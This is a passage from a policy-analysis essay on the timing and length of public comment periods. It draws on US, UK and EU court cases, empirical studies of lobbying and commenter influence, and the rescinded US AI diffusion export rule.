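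Agencies that lost in court over short comment periods had usually done something else wrong. One exception was a 10-day period for a Department of Labor rule, which a federal appeals court rejected in 2012 mainly because it was so short. In 2011, another court rejected a 28-day period at the Federal Communications Commission, which normally allowed 90 days and had circulated a draft of the final rule while comments were still coming in. In 2019, a California court objected when the Interior Department allowed 30 days for comments on repealing a rule that had originally received 120, and then failed to consider the comments fully. In 2021, two courts temporarily blocked an immigration rule with a 30-day period, partly because the government had proposed several related rules at different times and commenters could not assess their combined effect.

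These cases make it hard to say how much the length of the comment period itself mattered. A judge who sees that a draft final rule was circulating before the deadline has reason to think the agency had stopped considering comments, and adding another month to the comment period would not fix that problem.

The most direct recent dispute was *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC*, which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in September 2024. In 2020 the SEC had adopted rules for proxy advisers, firms that tell shareholders how to vote at company meetings. It later proposed to repeal parts of them and allowed 30 days for comment, over Thanksgiving and Christmas, compared with 60 days for the original proposal. The SEC refused requests for an extension.

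The trial judge called the choice "somewhat troubling" and the period perhaps "frustratingly short", but upheld it because commenters had already prepared their arguments in 2020. The Sixth Circuit agreed, treating 30 days as standard. Its majority also noted that the business groups had not identified any new argument or data they would have submitted with more time.

Judge Bush dissented. He considered 60 days the norm and saw no emergency that justified less. In his view, the SEC's refusal to extend the period suggested that it had already decided. He pointed out that several commenters had asked for more time to provide data on the economic effects of the repeal. Layne sides with him and argues that the majority should have asked why the SEC refused.

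The majority asked what the commenters would have said with another 30 days, which is a useful question for anyone interested in uptake. The Chamber of Commerce had years after the deadline to think of an answer but gave none, which is some evidence that the short period did little harm in this case. The same test would be harder on a small organisation that could not afford the missing study even after the deadline. A short period should also do the least damage when the rule is a repeal that follows a recent public debate.

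### An eight-week consultation on disability benefits

In England, where consultations must give respondents adequate time, a much longer period than those in the American cases was ruled unlawful. The UK government consulted from 5 September to 30 October 2023, just under eight weeks, on tightening the test used to decide which disabled people must look for or prepare for work. People who moved out of the most protected group stood to lose £390 a month and could face penalties if they didn't take part in work-related activities. Ellen Clifford, a disability rights campaigner affected by the system, challenged the consultation in court.

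In *Clifford v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025), the High Court judge Calver ruled for Clifford in January 2025 on three grounds. The government had not explained clearly that activities which were then voluntary would become compulsory and that many people would lose money. It had not admitted that saving money was one of its main reasons, and the consultation was too short. Calver rejected a further complaint that the government should have published estimates of the likely effects, because he did not think it had a duty to prepare them before consulting.

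Calver said that the lack of time would have made the consultation unlawful even without its other failings. This was a strong finding, since English judges intervene only when a consultation is seriously unfair. But his reasons depended heavily on the circumstances, so the ruling does not make eight weeks unlawful for other consultations. Many of those affected had mental health conditions or learning disabilities and needed time to get advice. The proposals came as a surprise, only months after a government paper that had not mentioned them, and the consultation overlapped with another one on disability. People also needed longer to work out what the government was proposing because the documents were misleading.

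According to the evidence, Inclusion Scotland, a disability organisation, tried to arrange an event for its members but could not hold it in the time available. Clifford said that her health left her unable to respond as she had wanted. The government argued that only a "tiny minority" of respondents had complained about the deadline. Calver did not accept that this settled the matter. A count of respondents' complaints also leaves out people who ran out of time to respond.

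Officials had warned in the summer of 2023 that an autumn announcement would not comply with the Gunning principles, and had recommended waiting until spring 2024. Ministers went ahead because they wanted to include the savings in a budget statement on 22 November, although the changes would not take effect until 2025 at the earliest. The government published its response on the day of the statement, 23 days after the consultation closed. With an extra month, the savings would have missed that statement, but the policy would not necessarily have been delayed.

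The disclosed emails also illustrate the problem of planned concessions. One proposal concerned a rule protecting people whose health would be at substantial risk if they had to prepare for work. In August 2023 the minister, commenting on the draft, suggested including an option to abolish this protection entirely. If the consultation went badly, the government could then amend it instead and "say we have listened". The government eventually chose to amend it. That does not prove the public comments had no effect, but a researcher comparing the options with the outcome could easily have counted this as a success for commenters.

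### The case for short periods

Consultation takes time and money even when officials run it well. *Strategic Avoidance and Rulemaking Procedures*, a paper on why agencies bypass notice and comment, lists staff time, the cost of publication and the delay while an agency collects and answers comments. People who would benefit from a rule go without it in the meantime, and they may never get it if the process runs into the next administration.

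Critics of longer comment periods can cite evidence that rules with extensions take longer to finish. In *Does Extending a Comment Period Equal Regulatory Delay?*, published in The Regulatory Review, Batkins (2015) examined 361 major rules that agencies completed between 2006 and 2014, including 88 with extended comment periods. The median time from a rule's first appearance on the government's agenda to its final publication was 795 days with an extension and 351 days without. Rules with extensions also missed their target dates by a median of 49.5 days, compared with seven days for the rest.

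The gap between those medians is 444 days, while a typical extension adds 30 to 60, so the extra comment days can account for at most about an eighth of the gap. Batkins calls extensions a symptom of delay and not its cause, because agencies tend to grant them for rules that are controversial or expensive, or that attract lawsuits. Such rules would have taken longer anyway. His figures support the modest claim that an extension of a month or two delays a rule by roughly that long.

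Speed matters more for AI than for most subjects, because developers release new models every few months. A rule that specifies a particular test or capability threshold could be out of date before it takes effect, and a comment based on experiments with an earlier model could be out of date too. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the legal limits to licensing AI models, notes that a US licensing rule would have to go through public comment, which can last 180 days for complex rules, and White House review.

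Two 90-day reviews and a 60-day comment period take 240 days. Cutting the comment period to 30 days would save an eighth of that time, and a smaller share once drafting is included. A shorter comment period therefore does little to speed up a major new rule on frontier models. The case for one is stronger when the other stages are fast, such as when an agency only needs to update a test whose purpose the public has already debated. Balla recommends that agencies publish a supplementary notice when changes in facts or technology have made the earlier comments stale. Agencies would have less reason to do this if they had to allow 60 days for comment each time.

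A short comment period can also be better than none. A Department of Transportation official told Balla that when the agency has good cause to skip comments altogether, it sometimes allows about a week for them anyway, so that anyone with a fundamental objection can still raise it. In August 2010 the EPA allowed two weeks on an economically significant oil spill rule, because the proposal only gave companies more time to comply with requirements that had already been through public comment. A strict 30-day minimum would have delayed that extension, and it might have led Department of Transportation officials to skip comments in their cases.

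## Input before the first draft compared with input after it

A longer comment period helps people respond to a draft, but it does not reopen the decisions the agency made while writing it. By the time a US agency publishes a proposed rule, staff have decided what problem the rule should solve, which options to study and whose data to use, and other offices have approved the draft.

In the earlier example of the invented aviation agency and delivery drones, a resident who reaches the staff early might persuade them to study fixed flight corridors that avoid homes altogether. Once the agency has proposed that drones stay 60 metres above homes, it has cost and noise estimates for that height, and commenters mostly argue about whether 60 should be 120. Anyone who still wants corridors is asking the staff to start another study.

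Environmental reviews have a stage for public input before the first draft, called scoping, but most US rules have no equivalent. Agencies can publish an advance notice before proposing a rule, but they usually don't. Yackee, in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, counted 647 rules that began with an advance notice between spring 1995 and spring 2006. Agencies issued 6,146 final rules through notice and comment over the same period.

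### Why agencies defend their drafts

Some of the resistance is ordinary reluctance to redo work. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) cite interviews with officials who had worked closely on 42 randomly chosen regulations. Their accounts suggested that the effort already spent on a proposal discouraged fundamental changes, as did the need to hold another round of comment if the rule changed too much.

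That second obstacle comes from the logical outgrowth test, under which a court can reject a final rule that people could not have foreseen from the proposal. In a 1985 case about chocolate milk, the Department of Agriculture had proposed changes to a food programme for low-income mothers and young children. The proposal discussed sugar in cereal and juice but left flavoured milk on the list of approved foods. Dozens of commenters asked the department to remove it, and the department agreed. Chocolate manufacturers, who had seen no reason to comment, sued. A federal appeals court sided with them and told the department to take comments again.

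The department lost in court for doing what advocates of public comment want. The ruling was still fair to the manufacturers, and it did not forbid the change. An agency that wants to make a large change can always propose the rule again. But for a significant rule, a second White House review and comment period typically add about four and a half months before staff read any new comments. Wagner and colleagues, in their 2011 study of EPA air toxics rules, point out that an agency may find it quicker to reject a good but far-reaching suggestion and risk a lawsuit.

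The test may also favour requests to delete a requirement over requests to add one. A deletion rarely surprises anyone, because the proposal has already put the requirement up for discussion, but an addition might. In the air toxics rules, the EPA rejected about a third of the comments that would have weakened a rule and more than half of those that would have strengthened it. This is consistent with the test having that effect, but the students who coded the comments often disagreed about the requests for stricter rules, and the EPA may instead have rejected those requests because they were larger or less well supported.

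A US agency can keep more options open by listing alternatives in its proposal or asking questions instead of offering a text. Most agencies write a draft rule before taking comments, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) routinely does not. Of 3,408 rules it issued between 1990 and 2007, only 390 started with the text of a proposed rule. The FCC often follows an open-ended notice with further notices, settling some issues and asking for more comment on others.

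### What early commenters achieved

Naughton, Schmid and colleagues (2009) published the first quantitative study of comments sent before a proposal, *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development*. They examined 36 Department of Transportation rules that began with an advance notice and almost 500 comments on them, and interviewed officials. They concluded that early commenters strongly influenced what the agencies proposed and helped to stop rules they did not want.

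Yackee then studied off-the-record contact between commenters and officials, using 19 rules from seven transport agencies on subjects such as school bus safety and bridge inspections. The advance notices for these rules had drawn 619 comments. Yackee's team sampled 230 of the commenters and interviewed 133 by telephone, asking whether they had communicated with officials about the rule apart from their written comment. Separately, coders compared each advance notice with the agency's next document, either a proposed rule or a notice of withdrawal, and judged whether the government's role had grown, shrunk or stayed the same. The study counted a commenter as successful if the agency moved in the direction the commenter wanted.

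By that measure, 91 of the 133 succeeded, and 68 of those 91 had wanted less regulation. Of the 126 who answered the question about contacts, 49 had contacted officials privately, most of them face to face. After adjusting for White House review and for whether Congress had ordered the advance notice, Yackee estimated that a private contact raised the chance of success from 58% to 82%.

People with private contacts were also more likely to have given officials data, studies or suggested wording. This may help explain their success, since officials writing a technical rule need such material and can ask follow-up questions in a meeting. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because someone with good data might have succeeded without the meeting.

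The evidence that written comments have influence is less clear. About 65% of the people interviewed thought their comment had influenced the agency, but they were not clearly more likely than the others to have got the change they wanted. This comparison tests people's beliefs about their comments, not the comments' actual influence. Still, Yackee's results support talking to officials early more strongly than writing to them early.

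### Rules that disappear

Early input can also end a rule before anyone has a draft to compare with a final text. Agencies withdrew seven of the 19 rules Yackee studied. For those seven, private contact was associated with a rise in the chance of success from 43% to 84%. For the 12 rules that agencies completed, the rise was from 64% to 82%. Yackee calls these results suggestive because only 41 of the people interviewed had commented on a withdrawn rule.

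The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* describes a larger study that supports the same conclusion. Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese studied 69 federal agencies from 2008 to 2014. When business lobbying of an agency was one standard deviation higher, the agency issued 25% fewer proposals, and the pattern also held for significant rules alone. When businesses lobbied an agency heavily before a proposal and then filed comments opposing the proposal, the agency was nearly certain to withdraw it.

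Acs and Coglianese think lobbying intimidates regulators because it shows that a business is able and willing to fight them in Congress, the White House or the courts. Recent lobbying mattered more than older lobbying, which fits this explanation because older lobbying is weaker evidence of whether a company would fight now. Alternatively, businesses may put more effort into lobbying agencies whose leaders already sympathise with them, and those leaders would propose fewer rules anyway. The study controlled for presidential administrations, but an agency's attitude can change during a single administration.

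If even part of the effect is real, businesses won some of their largest victories by stopping rules before anyone proposed them. Other rules may never have been proposed because an early commenter convinced staff that the idea was bad, which is what consultation is supposed to do.

### How much still changes after a draft

Comments on a draft can still be useful. Wagner and West's team followed 125 rules from the early 1980s to 2009, using the agencies' public files to record each contact from the start of work to the final rule. They chose three programmes: EPA rules that make manufacturers test chemicals for toxicity, workplace rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and FCC broadcasting rules.

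| | EPA | OSHA | FCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules studied | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Recorded contacts before the proposal | 55% | 21% | 9% |
| Recorded contacts during the comment stage | 16% | 68% | 38% |
| Recorded contacts after the comment stage | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| Industry's share of comments | 89% | 66% | 67% |

The agencies kept different records, so the percentages are only a rough guide. OSHA's comment stage includes public hearings where participants can cross-examine one another's witnesses. The FCC lets commenters reply to each other after the main deadline, which partly explains its large share of late contacts. The FCC's figure for industry leaves out two rules that attracted thousands of comments from individuals.

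OSHA's safety rules, which deal with hazards such as collapsing masonry, changed the most, and the agency accepted nearly two comments on them for every one it rejected. It rejected most comments on health rules, which depend on its own scientists' assessment of a chemical. Wagner and colleagues suggest that companies and workers knew more than OSHA's staff about machinery and working practices but had less to add on toxicology. If so, commenters can change a finished draft more easily when they know something the staff do not.

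The agencies also did not simply follow the most numerous commenters. About two-thirds of the comments on OSHA's rules came from industry, yet 51% of the changes made the rules stricter and 42% made them less strict. The stricter changes also count against the idea that the logical outgrowth test always pushes agencies towards deleting requirements.

The EPA rejected more than twice as many comments as it accepted, although nearly all of them came from industry and nobody opposed them. Staff may have judged the requests on their merits. In one case, they tightened a test rule they had developed with industry and then rejected industry's objections. Another possibility is that the bargaining was already over. In the three EPA rules the team studied closely, industry had either drafted the proposal or negotiated it with staff, who may have seen no reason to make further concessions. The study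 cannot separate these explanations because it had no earlier text to compare with the proposals. It measured influence only after the proposals were published, when it may have been weakest.

### Is it the timing or the commenter?

Yackee's success rate of 68% can't be compared directly with the 38% of substantive requests that agencies granted in Shapiro's study, so the two figures don't show that early comments work nearly twice as well. Yackee asked whether a rule moved in the general direction a commenter wanted, while Shapiro asked whether an agency granted a particular request. A company that wanted ten requirements removed and saw one removed would count as a success in the first study and mostly a failure in the second. Success is also hard to compare for any consultation that starts with open questions, as some on AI have done, because there is no draft against which to measure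 a change.

The two transport studies very probably share some of the same rules, so they are not really separate evidence either. Yackee worked on both, and describes the later study's 19 rules as part of a larger project with 17 others. That makes 36 rules, the same number as in the earlier study. Everyone who commented on a rule faced the same outcome, so the later study has 133 people but only 19 decisions. Yackee's statistics allow for this, but a few unusual rules could still affect the result a good deal.

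Early commenters also differ from later ones. They follow the agency closely enough to answer an advance notice, they often have data ready, and some know the staff. Research by William West, cited in the 2021 study, found that most participation during drafting happens because the agency asks for it. An official who calls a state highway engineer for advice probably already respects that engineer's judgement. If the proposal then matches the engineer's view, the call may have changed the official's mind or only confirmed what the official already thought.

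The way agencies choose which rules get an advance notice also complicates the comparison. Officials told Yackee that they used advance notices to gather information, test reactions to ideas and look for an approach that people could accept. An agency that does this is probably less decided than one that goes straight to a proposal, so its rules would be easier to influence at any stage. An advance notice would then achieve much less on a rule whose outcome was already clear. Yackee found that rules with and without advance notices were similar in importance and in the length of their official summaries, but neither measure shows whether an agency has made up its mind.

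Congress had ordered the advance notice for six of the 19 rules, so the agency's indecision cannot explain why it asked early on those six. Commenters on them were about as likely to succeed as commenters on the other 13. This is weak evidence that early timing itself matters, although six rules are too few to settle the question, and Congress may order advance notices on subjects where it expects agencies to listen.

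A stronger test would follow the same organisations across many rules and compare the outcomes of similar requests they made before and after the draft. This would control for differences between commenters but, like any test of timing, would also require the agency's internal notes.

There are good reasons to expect an early comment to achieve more than the same comment sent later. Staff most need information while they are writing, they have less to undo if they change course, and no court can object that the public was not warned of the change. But these reasons are based more on how agencies work than on measured effects, and nobody has yet shown how much more an early comment achieves.

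### Who gets in early

The early stage is also the least visible. In 1977, a federal appeals court held that agencies generally don't have to disclose in the public file contacts with outside parties that occur before they propose a rule, though they must record later ones. The EPA recorded many of its early contacts anyway, which allowed Wagner, Barnes and Peters to count them for 90 air toxics rules.

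| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |

Industry outnumbered public interest groups by about 15 to one during the comment period and by 120 to one in informal contacts before it. Industry and the EPA also exchanged about 86 letters per rule about formal requests for information. The law required the EPA to base its limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieved, so it had to ask companies how their plants worked. A large number of contacts therefore doesn't prove that companies got their way.

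Some companies tried to do more than answer questions. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official, interviewed for an earlier study, whose company spent about nine months turning its own operating practices into a 300-page draft regulation. The company gave the draft to the EPA before the agency had started work, and the official thought it had "a tremendous impact". Few charities could afford to prepare such a document.

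The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues believe that environmental groups brought most or all of the lawsuits behind those deadlines. The groups used their limited money to make sure that rules appeared at all, and then took little part in writing them. The deadlines may have worked against them, since an agency in a hurry depends even more on whoever can supply data quickly.

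OSHA's formaldehyde rule is an example of unequal access. In the early 1980s, while OSHA was considering emergency limits, a senior official in its health standards office met every month with a lawyer for the industry's trade association. OSHA then refused a union's petition for emergency limits and held technical meetings with the industry. Union representatives asked several times for meetings but got no reply. But when OSHA later explained its final rule, it accepted points from academics and nonprofit groups far more often than it rejected them, while it accepted and rejected industry's points about equally often. The public stage seems to have made up for some of the earlier imbalance, but by then workers had gone years without a limit.

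Business does not dominate early access everywhere. In Yackee's study of transport rules, 39% of the people with private contacts came from government bodies, mostly state transport departments. Businesses made up 31%, and other groups and individuals another 31%. Government participants gave their own contacts the highest ratings for influence, and businesses gave theirs the lowest. The two studies may differ partly because of whom they counted, since Yackee's covered only people who had answered a public notice, while the EPA figures cover anyone who contacted the agency.

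Small players can also sometimes influence a decision before the first draft. Before the FCC proposed to open part of the FM band to low-power community radio stations, it received two petitions and 13,000 inquiries from people interested in running one. It went ahead despite objections from established broadcasters, and sided with the low-power advocates more often than not in the notices that followed. The would-be operators knew what they wanted and could ask for it without an engineering study.

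If governments ask for views earlier, the people who already watch the agency are likely to answer first. An open invitation makes little difference. The 19 transport rules drew about 33 early comments each, and 84% of the people Yackee interviewed came from interest groups. Anyone who wants public comment to matter more therefore faces an awkward choice, because officials are easiest to persuade at the stage outsiders are least likely to hear about.

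In *Democratizing Rule Development*, Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski propose changing who takes part before a rule is proposed. They spoke to dozens of officials for a study commissioned by ACUS and found that many agencies do consult people at this stage, through methods such as focus groups and online outreach. But the efforts tend to be improvised, and many rely on people to volunteer. They usually miss groups such as smaller businesses, local and tribal governments, independent experts and the people a rule is meant to protect.

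Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski want agencies to plan for this from the start of each rule. Staff would identify what information they lack and who might have it, approach those people directly, and help newcomers take part. Where a group still could not speak for itself, someone would represent its interests. Different people might be useful at different points. A nurse could describe how staff use a piece of equipment before the agency chooses its options, and a manufacturer could check the figures once there is a draft. President Obama's Executive Order 13563 already asks agencies to seek the views of people likely to be affected before they publish a proposal, but it lets agencies decide how.

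Officials' accounts are good evidence of what agencies try, but less so of whether those efforts change their rules. Targeted outreach also takes staff time, and it lets officials choose whom they hear from, so they could invite people who agree with them.

Publishing a record of early meetings would make that harder to hide, but Yackee warns that it might also make companies and officials less frank. Yackee suggests that some privacy may be acceptable early on if the public can comment on the draft later. That argument is weaker where the draft is hard to change, as it seems to have been for the EPA's chemical test rules.

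A draft also helps people with little time or money, because they can see exactly what the agency intends to do. Critics of the FCC's open-ended notices say the notices favour participants with greater resources, who can follow a case through several rounds and supply the analysis the notice leaves out. A small radio station can object to a proposed fee in a page, but would need much longer to answer a general question about how the agency should fund its work.

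## Asking the public after the decision has been made

Officials find it hard to change a draft because of the work they have put into it, but they can usually still drop it without breaking a promise or disturbing anyone. Some governments commit much further before they ask for comments. A minister may announce a preferred option on the day the consultation opens. Officials may settle the matter privately while the documents still describe a proposal. Or an agency may put a rule into force and invite comments afterwards.

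Some commitments made before a consultation are harder to undo than others. Dropping a stated preference may embarrass a minister for a few weeks. Reversing a decision that other plans depend on means redoing those plans too. An agency that wants to change a rule already in force has to write another rule, and by then people have spent money complying with the first.

Adopting a rule before asking for comments also means that the new rule stays in place if officials do nothing about the comments, whereas the old law stays in place if they abandon a rule they have only proposed.

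### Rules that take effect first

The good cause exception in the Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies skip notice and comment when they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Agencies tend to call comment impracticable when a statute sets a tight deadline, and unnecessary when they are correcting an address or repeating what Congress has already decided. They use the public interest argument in emergencies, as the Interior Department did to impose new drilling safety measures immediately after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Interim final rules usually take effect immediately, and agencies say they will publish a final version with any changes.

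Agencies issue rules without first proposing them for comment more often than many specialists had assumed. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010. It estimated that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules, those with large economic effects, without a proposal. Agencies cited good cause for skipping the proposal in 77% of these cases. The health and agriculture departments accounted for roughly 62% of the major rules without a proposal, while the EPA proposed all 30 of its major rules first.

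GAO then examined 123 of the major rules that agencies had issued without first proposing them. About 70% involved payments to the public, such as disaster aid, which the recipients presumably wanted quickly. In 35 cases the agency had no discretion over the substance, so comments could not have changed it. Agencies asked for comments on 77 of the other 88. By mid-2012 they had issued follow-up rules for 51 of the 77 and changed the text of 31, most often in response to comments. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, removed two requirements from a rule on screening air cargo, which made the rule cheaper to follow.

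For the other 26 rules, the agencies published no follow-up or reply. One of these rules defined "pre-existing condition" for the 2010 health reform, and its 4,627 comments went unanswered.

Agencies changed about 40% of the rules on which they had asked for comments, which shows that late comments are not futile. The rate was 61% among rules with a follow-up, but that figure is less informative because an agency has to issue a follow-up to amend its rule and doesn't have to issue one if it is happy with the rule. Neither figure measures how often individual requests succeeded.

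GAO recommended that the White House budget office encourage agencies to answer late comments. The office refused at first. It later agreed that agencies should respond, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), published in September, covers major rules from January 2013 to January 2025.

| | 2003–2010 | 2013–January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Major rules without a proposal that GAO studied closely | 123 | 116 interim final rules |
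| Agency asked for comments | 77 | 115 |
| Agency issued a follow-up rule | 51 | 52 |
| Agency changed the text | 31 | Not counted |
| No follow-up rule | 26 of the 77 | 64 of the 116 |

Agencies now almost always ask for comments on interim final rules, but they issued a final rule for fewer than half of the 116 studied. The pandemic is part of the reason. Thirty of the interim rules set the terms of an emergency loan programme for small businesses, and agencies had little reason to perfect those terms once the lending had stopped. When agencies issued a final rule, they discussed the comments in 49 of 52 cases.

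The newer report does not show whether agencies skip proposals more or less often than before. It leaves out rules that agencies issued without a proposal under other names, so its totals can't be compared with the 35%. Its coverage also ends on the day President Trump returned to office, so it does not include his administration's use of good cause to repeal rules. GAO says the long-term effect of that policy is not yet known.

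Skipping the proposal does not prove that an agency has a closed mind. *Strategic Avoidance and Rulemaking Procedures* found that agencies with more extreme political leanings used notice and comment more often than moderate ones, while less skilled agencies were more likely to avoid it. If agencies mainly skipped comments to protect decisions they cared about, the more extreme agencies would probably have used notice and comment less often. Agencies seem to skip it more to save effort. The paper also cites research by Connor Raso, who found that agencies overuse the exceptions mostly because courts are unlikely to punish them.

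### Whether late comments get a fair reading

Even an agency that had innocent reasons for adopting a rule without first proposing it for comment may find it hard to reconsider. Hickman and Thomson (2016), in *Open Minds and Harmless Errors*, argue that officials who have publicly adopted a rule tend to prefer the status quo, notice evidence that supports it and defend what they have already done. A Treasury official told them that the department puts much more effort into temporary tax regulations, which bind people at once, than into proposed ones. Its staff therefore have more to defend when the comments arrive. People may also expect to be ignored and not bother to comment.

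This is plausible, but it rests on general psychology and an anecdote. Nobody has compared how agencies treat the same comment before and after adoption. GAO later found that 109 of the 115 interim final rules that invited comments received some, and one received more than 120,000, which is also evidence against the idea that people don't bother to comment.

Before 2020, American appeals courts disagreed about whether an agency that should have taken comments before adopting a rule could fix the mistake by taking them afterward. Some courts gave late comments no weight, while others thought they cured the problem completely. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a middle position and asked whether the agency had kept an open mind, which it could show by changing the rule or by discussing the comments carefully. In one tax case, the government had received a single comment and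 changed nothing, but the court accepted its thorough reply as proof of an open mind.

Hickman and Thomson think this test is too easy to pass, because an agency can learn to write a thorough reply without reconsidering anything. They want courts to presume that rules issued before public comment are invalid unless the agency proves that the late comments worked as well as early ones would have. Judges would also look at the agency's motives, because an agency that adopted a rule to win a pending lawsuit, for example, is unlikely to accept a comment that would make it lose.

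They do not want courts to ignore late comments altogether. An agency may sincerely believe it has good cause and still want comments in case a judge disagrees. If late comments could never help the rule survive in court, the agency would have less reason to ask for them.

In 2017, three U.S. departments issued interim final rules that let employers with religious or moral objections leave contraception out of their staff health plans. The departments took comments for 60 days and received more than 56,000. In November 2018 they issued final rules with only minor changes. An appeals court called the two versions "virtually identical" and concluded that the departments had not kept an open mind. The Supreme Court ruled for the departments in *Little Sisters of the Poor Saints Peter and Paul Home v. Pennsylvania* (2020), which made it easier for agencies to take comments after issuing a rule.

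The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the interim rules had contained everything the Act requires in a notice of a proposed rule, whatever the departments called them. The departments had then taken comments, explained the final rules and waited at least 30 days before putting them into effect. The Act requires nothing more, so judges could not also require the departments to show they had kept an open mind. The court did not decide whether the departments had good cause to issue the interim rules without proposing them first.

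A judge can still block an interim rule that lacks good cause, as the trial court did in this case. But the agency can keep the comments it has collected and adopt much the same policy as a final rule. Another appeals court warned in 1979 that agencies could skip the proposal, invite comments later and republish the rule before a court could act.

Opponents can still challenge the agency's reasoning, and unanswered comments strengthen their case. In August 2025, nearly seven years after the final rules, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2025) set aside the contraception exemptions as arbitrary and capricious.

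### The AI diffusion rule

The United States has regulated frontier AI in this way. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule set up worldwide licensing for exports of advanced AI chips and controlled exports of the most capable closed models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. BIS did not have to claim good cause, because the export control statute exempts such rules from the Act's comment requirements.

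*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, says the rule came out of a broad process across government. Other departments had therefore agreed to the text before the government invited public comment.

The comment period ran from 15 January to mid-May (BIS, 2025), about twice the 60 days that presidents have recommended. But exporters had to comply with most of the rule by 15 May, 120 days after publication (BIS, 2025). A company that used the whole comment period would have sent its letter just as the rule became binding, leaving BIS no time to change anything before companies had reorganised their sales.

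That problem never arose, because on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, as Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reported. The department was supposed to follow with a formal notice and a replacement. In September, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the government still only planned to repeal the old rule, and that it would publish the replacement as a proposed rule first. The law firm Baker Botts noted that the August target for doing so had already passed.

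The department announced the rule's withdrawal before the comment period had closed, and it gave no account of what the comments said. Officials may have read the early comments among the 67 in the government's record, but they did not wait for the rest. Because companies had objected to the rule, comparing only the comments with the outcome would make this look like a great success for commenters.

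The election explains more of the outcome, because a Democratic administration that had just agreed on the rule would probably have done no more than amend it. The new administration had no stake in the text and could blame its predecessor for any mistakes. The long comment period also meant that the people deciding what to do with the comments had not committed themselves to the rule.

The election probably made officials willing to drop a Biden rule, and lobbying helped persuade them to drop this one. The new administration kept many of the earlier controls on chip exports, so the change of president does not fully explain the withdrawal. Companies had singled out this rule, with Nvidia and Oracle attacking it publicly in January and Microsoft calling for changes in February. When the department announced the withdrawal, it complained, as the companies had, of burdens on American companies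 and damage to relations with countries that the rule had placed in a lower tier. The written comments may have supplied some detail, but nothing in the public record shows that they changed the outcome.

### Decisions taken in substance

An agency can publish a proposal and follow every required step after it has already decided what to do. American courts intervene only in extreme cases. The leading case began in 1978, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed to restrict television advertising aimed at children. The commission's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had already criticised such advertising in speeches, letters and interviews. Advertisers asked a court to remove him from the proceeding, and a trial judge agreed.

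A federal appeals court overruled the judge in *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979). It held that challengers must show, by clear and convincing evidence, that an official has an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the decision. The court set the standard this high because people who write rules are more like legislators than judges. Presidents often appoint them because of their views, and they could not do the job if having views disqualified them. But officials hardly ever announce that they will ignore all the evidence, so challengers hardly ever win, even when an official's mind is closed.

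Advertisers had failed to prove that Pertschuk's mind was closed, but they could oppose the proposal through Congress without persuading him. In 1980, after heavy lobbying by the affected industries, Congress restricted the commission's power to regulate children's advertising. Pertschuk withdrew from the proceeding that same year, and the commission abandoned the proposal in 1981.

English judges can apply the Gunning principles, which require a public body to consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage. Greenpeace won a case on nuclear power in February 2007. The government had promised in 2003 to hold "the fullest public consultation" before deciding to support new nuclear power stations. In January 2006 it opened a 12-week consultation on general energy policy that included some questions about nuclear power. In July it announced that new stations should go ahead.

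The judge, Jeremy Sullivan, ruled that the consultation was seriously flawed and unfair. He thought the consultation paper read like a first-stage document about which issues mattered. It made no proposal to build and gave too little information about the costs and what would happen to the waste. Important information on both came out only after the consultation had closed. The government had asked people which issues it should consider, then treated their answers as the consultation on whether to build. Sullivan could rule this unfair without finding that ministers had secretly made up their minds.

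Tony Blair, then prime minister, said at once that the ruling would affect the process but not the policy. The government ran a second, longer consultation in 2007 with a clear proposal and much more information. Greenpeace and other environmental groups pulled out before the end because they thought the outcome was fixed. In January 2008 the government confirmed that it would support new nuclear stations. Ministers may sincerely have found the case for nuclear power stronger than the case against it. Greenpeace's court victory led to a better explanation and a delay of about 18 months, but it did not change the decision.

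In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration by the European Commission, which had skipped its usual public consultations and impact assessments for several proposals without properly justifying its claim that they were urgent. The proposals concerned farm subsidies, migrant smuggling, and companies' duties to report on and deal with their environmental and social effects. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission for such failures but cannot cancel a law.

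In the most striking case, the Commission discussed its proposal on companies' duties at closed meetings, mainly with industry representatives, and gave its own departments less than a day over a weekend to comment on the draft. Anjinho accepted that the Commission sometimes has to move fast, but thought it still had to meet basic standards of openness and evidence. The Commission's decision was not final, because the European Parliament and national governments could still amend these proposals. But the Commission had chosen the starting text, and the groups it left out had to ask legislators to undo something that industry had helped to shape.

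The Commission's April 2026 changes address part of this criticism, but they would not have guaranteed a call for evidence in these cases because of the waiver for urgent proposals.

### Britain's preferred option on copyright and AI

An announced preference is the mildest of these commitments, and one consultation on AI shows how quickly a government can drop it. On 17 December 2024 the UK government opened a ten-week consultation on whether AI developers should be allowed to train models on copyrighted works without permission. It set out four options and said it preferred the one that would let developers copy any work they could lawfully access, unless the owner had opted out, and require them to be more open about what they used.

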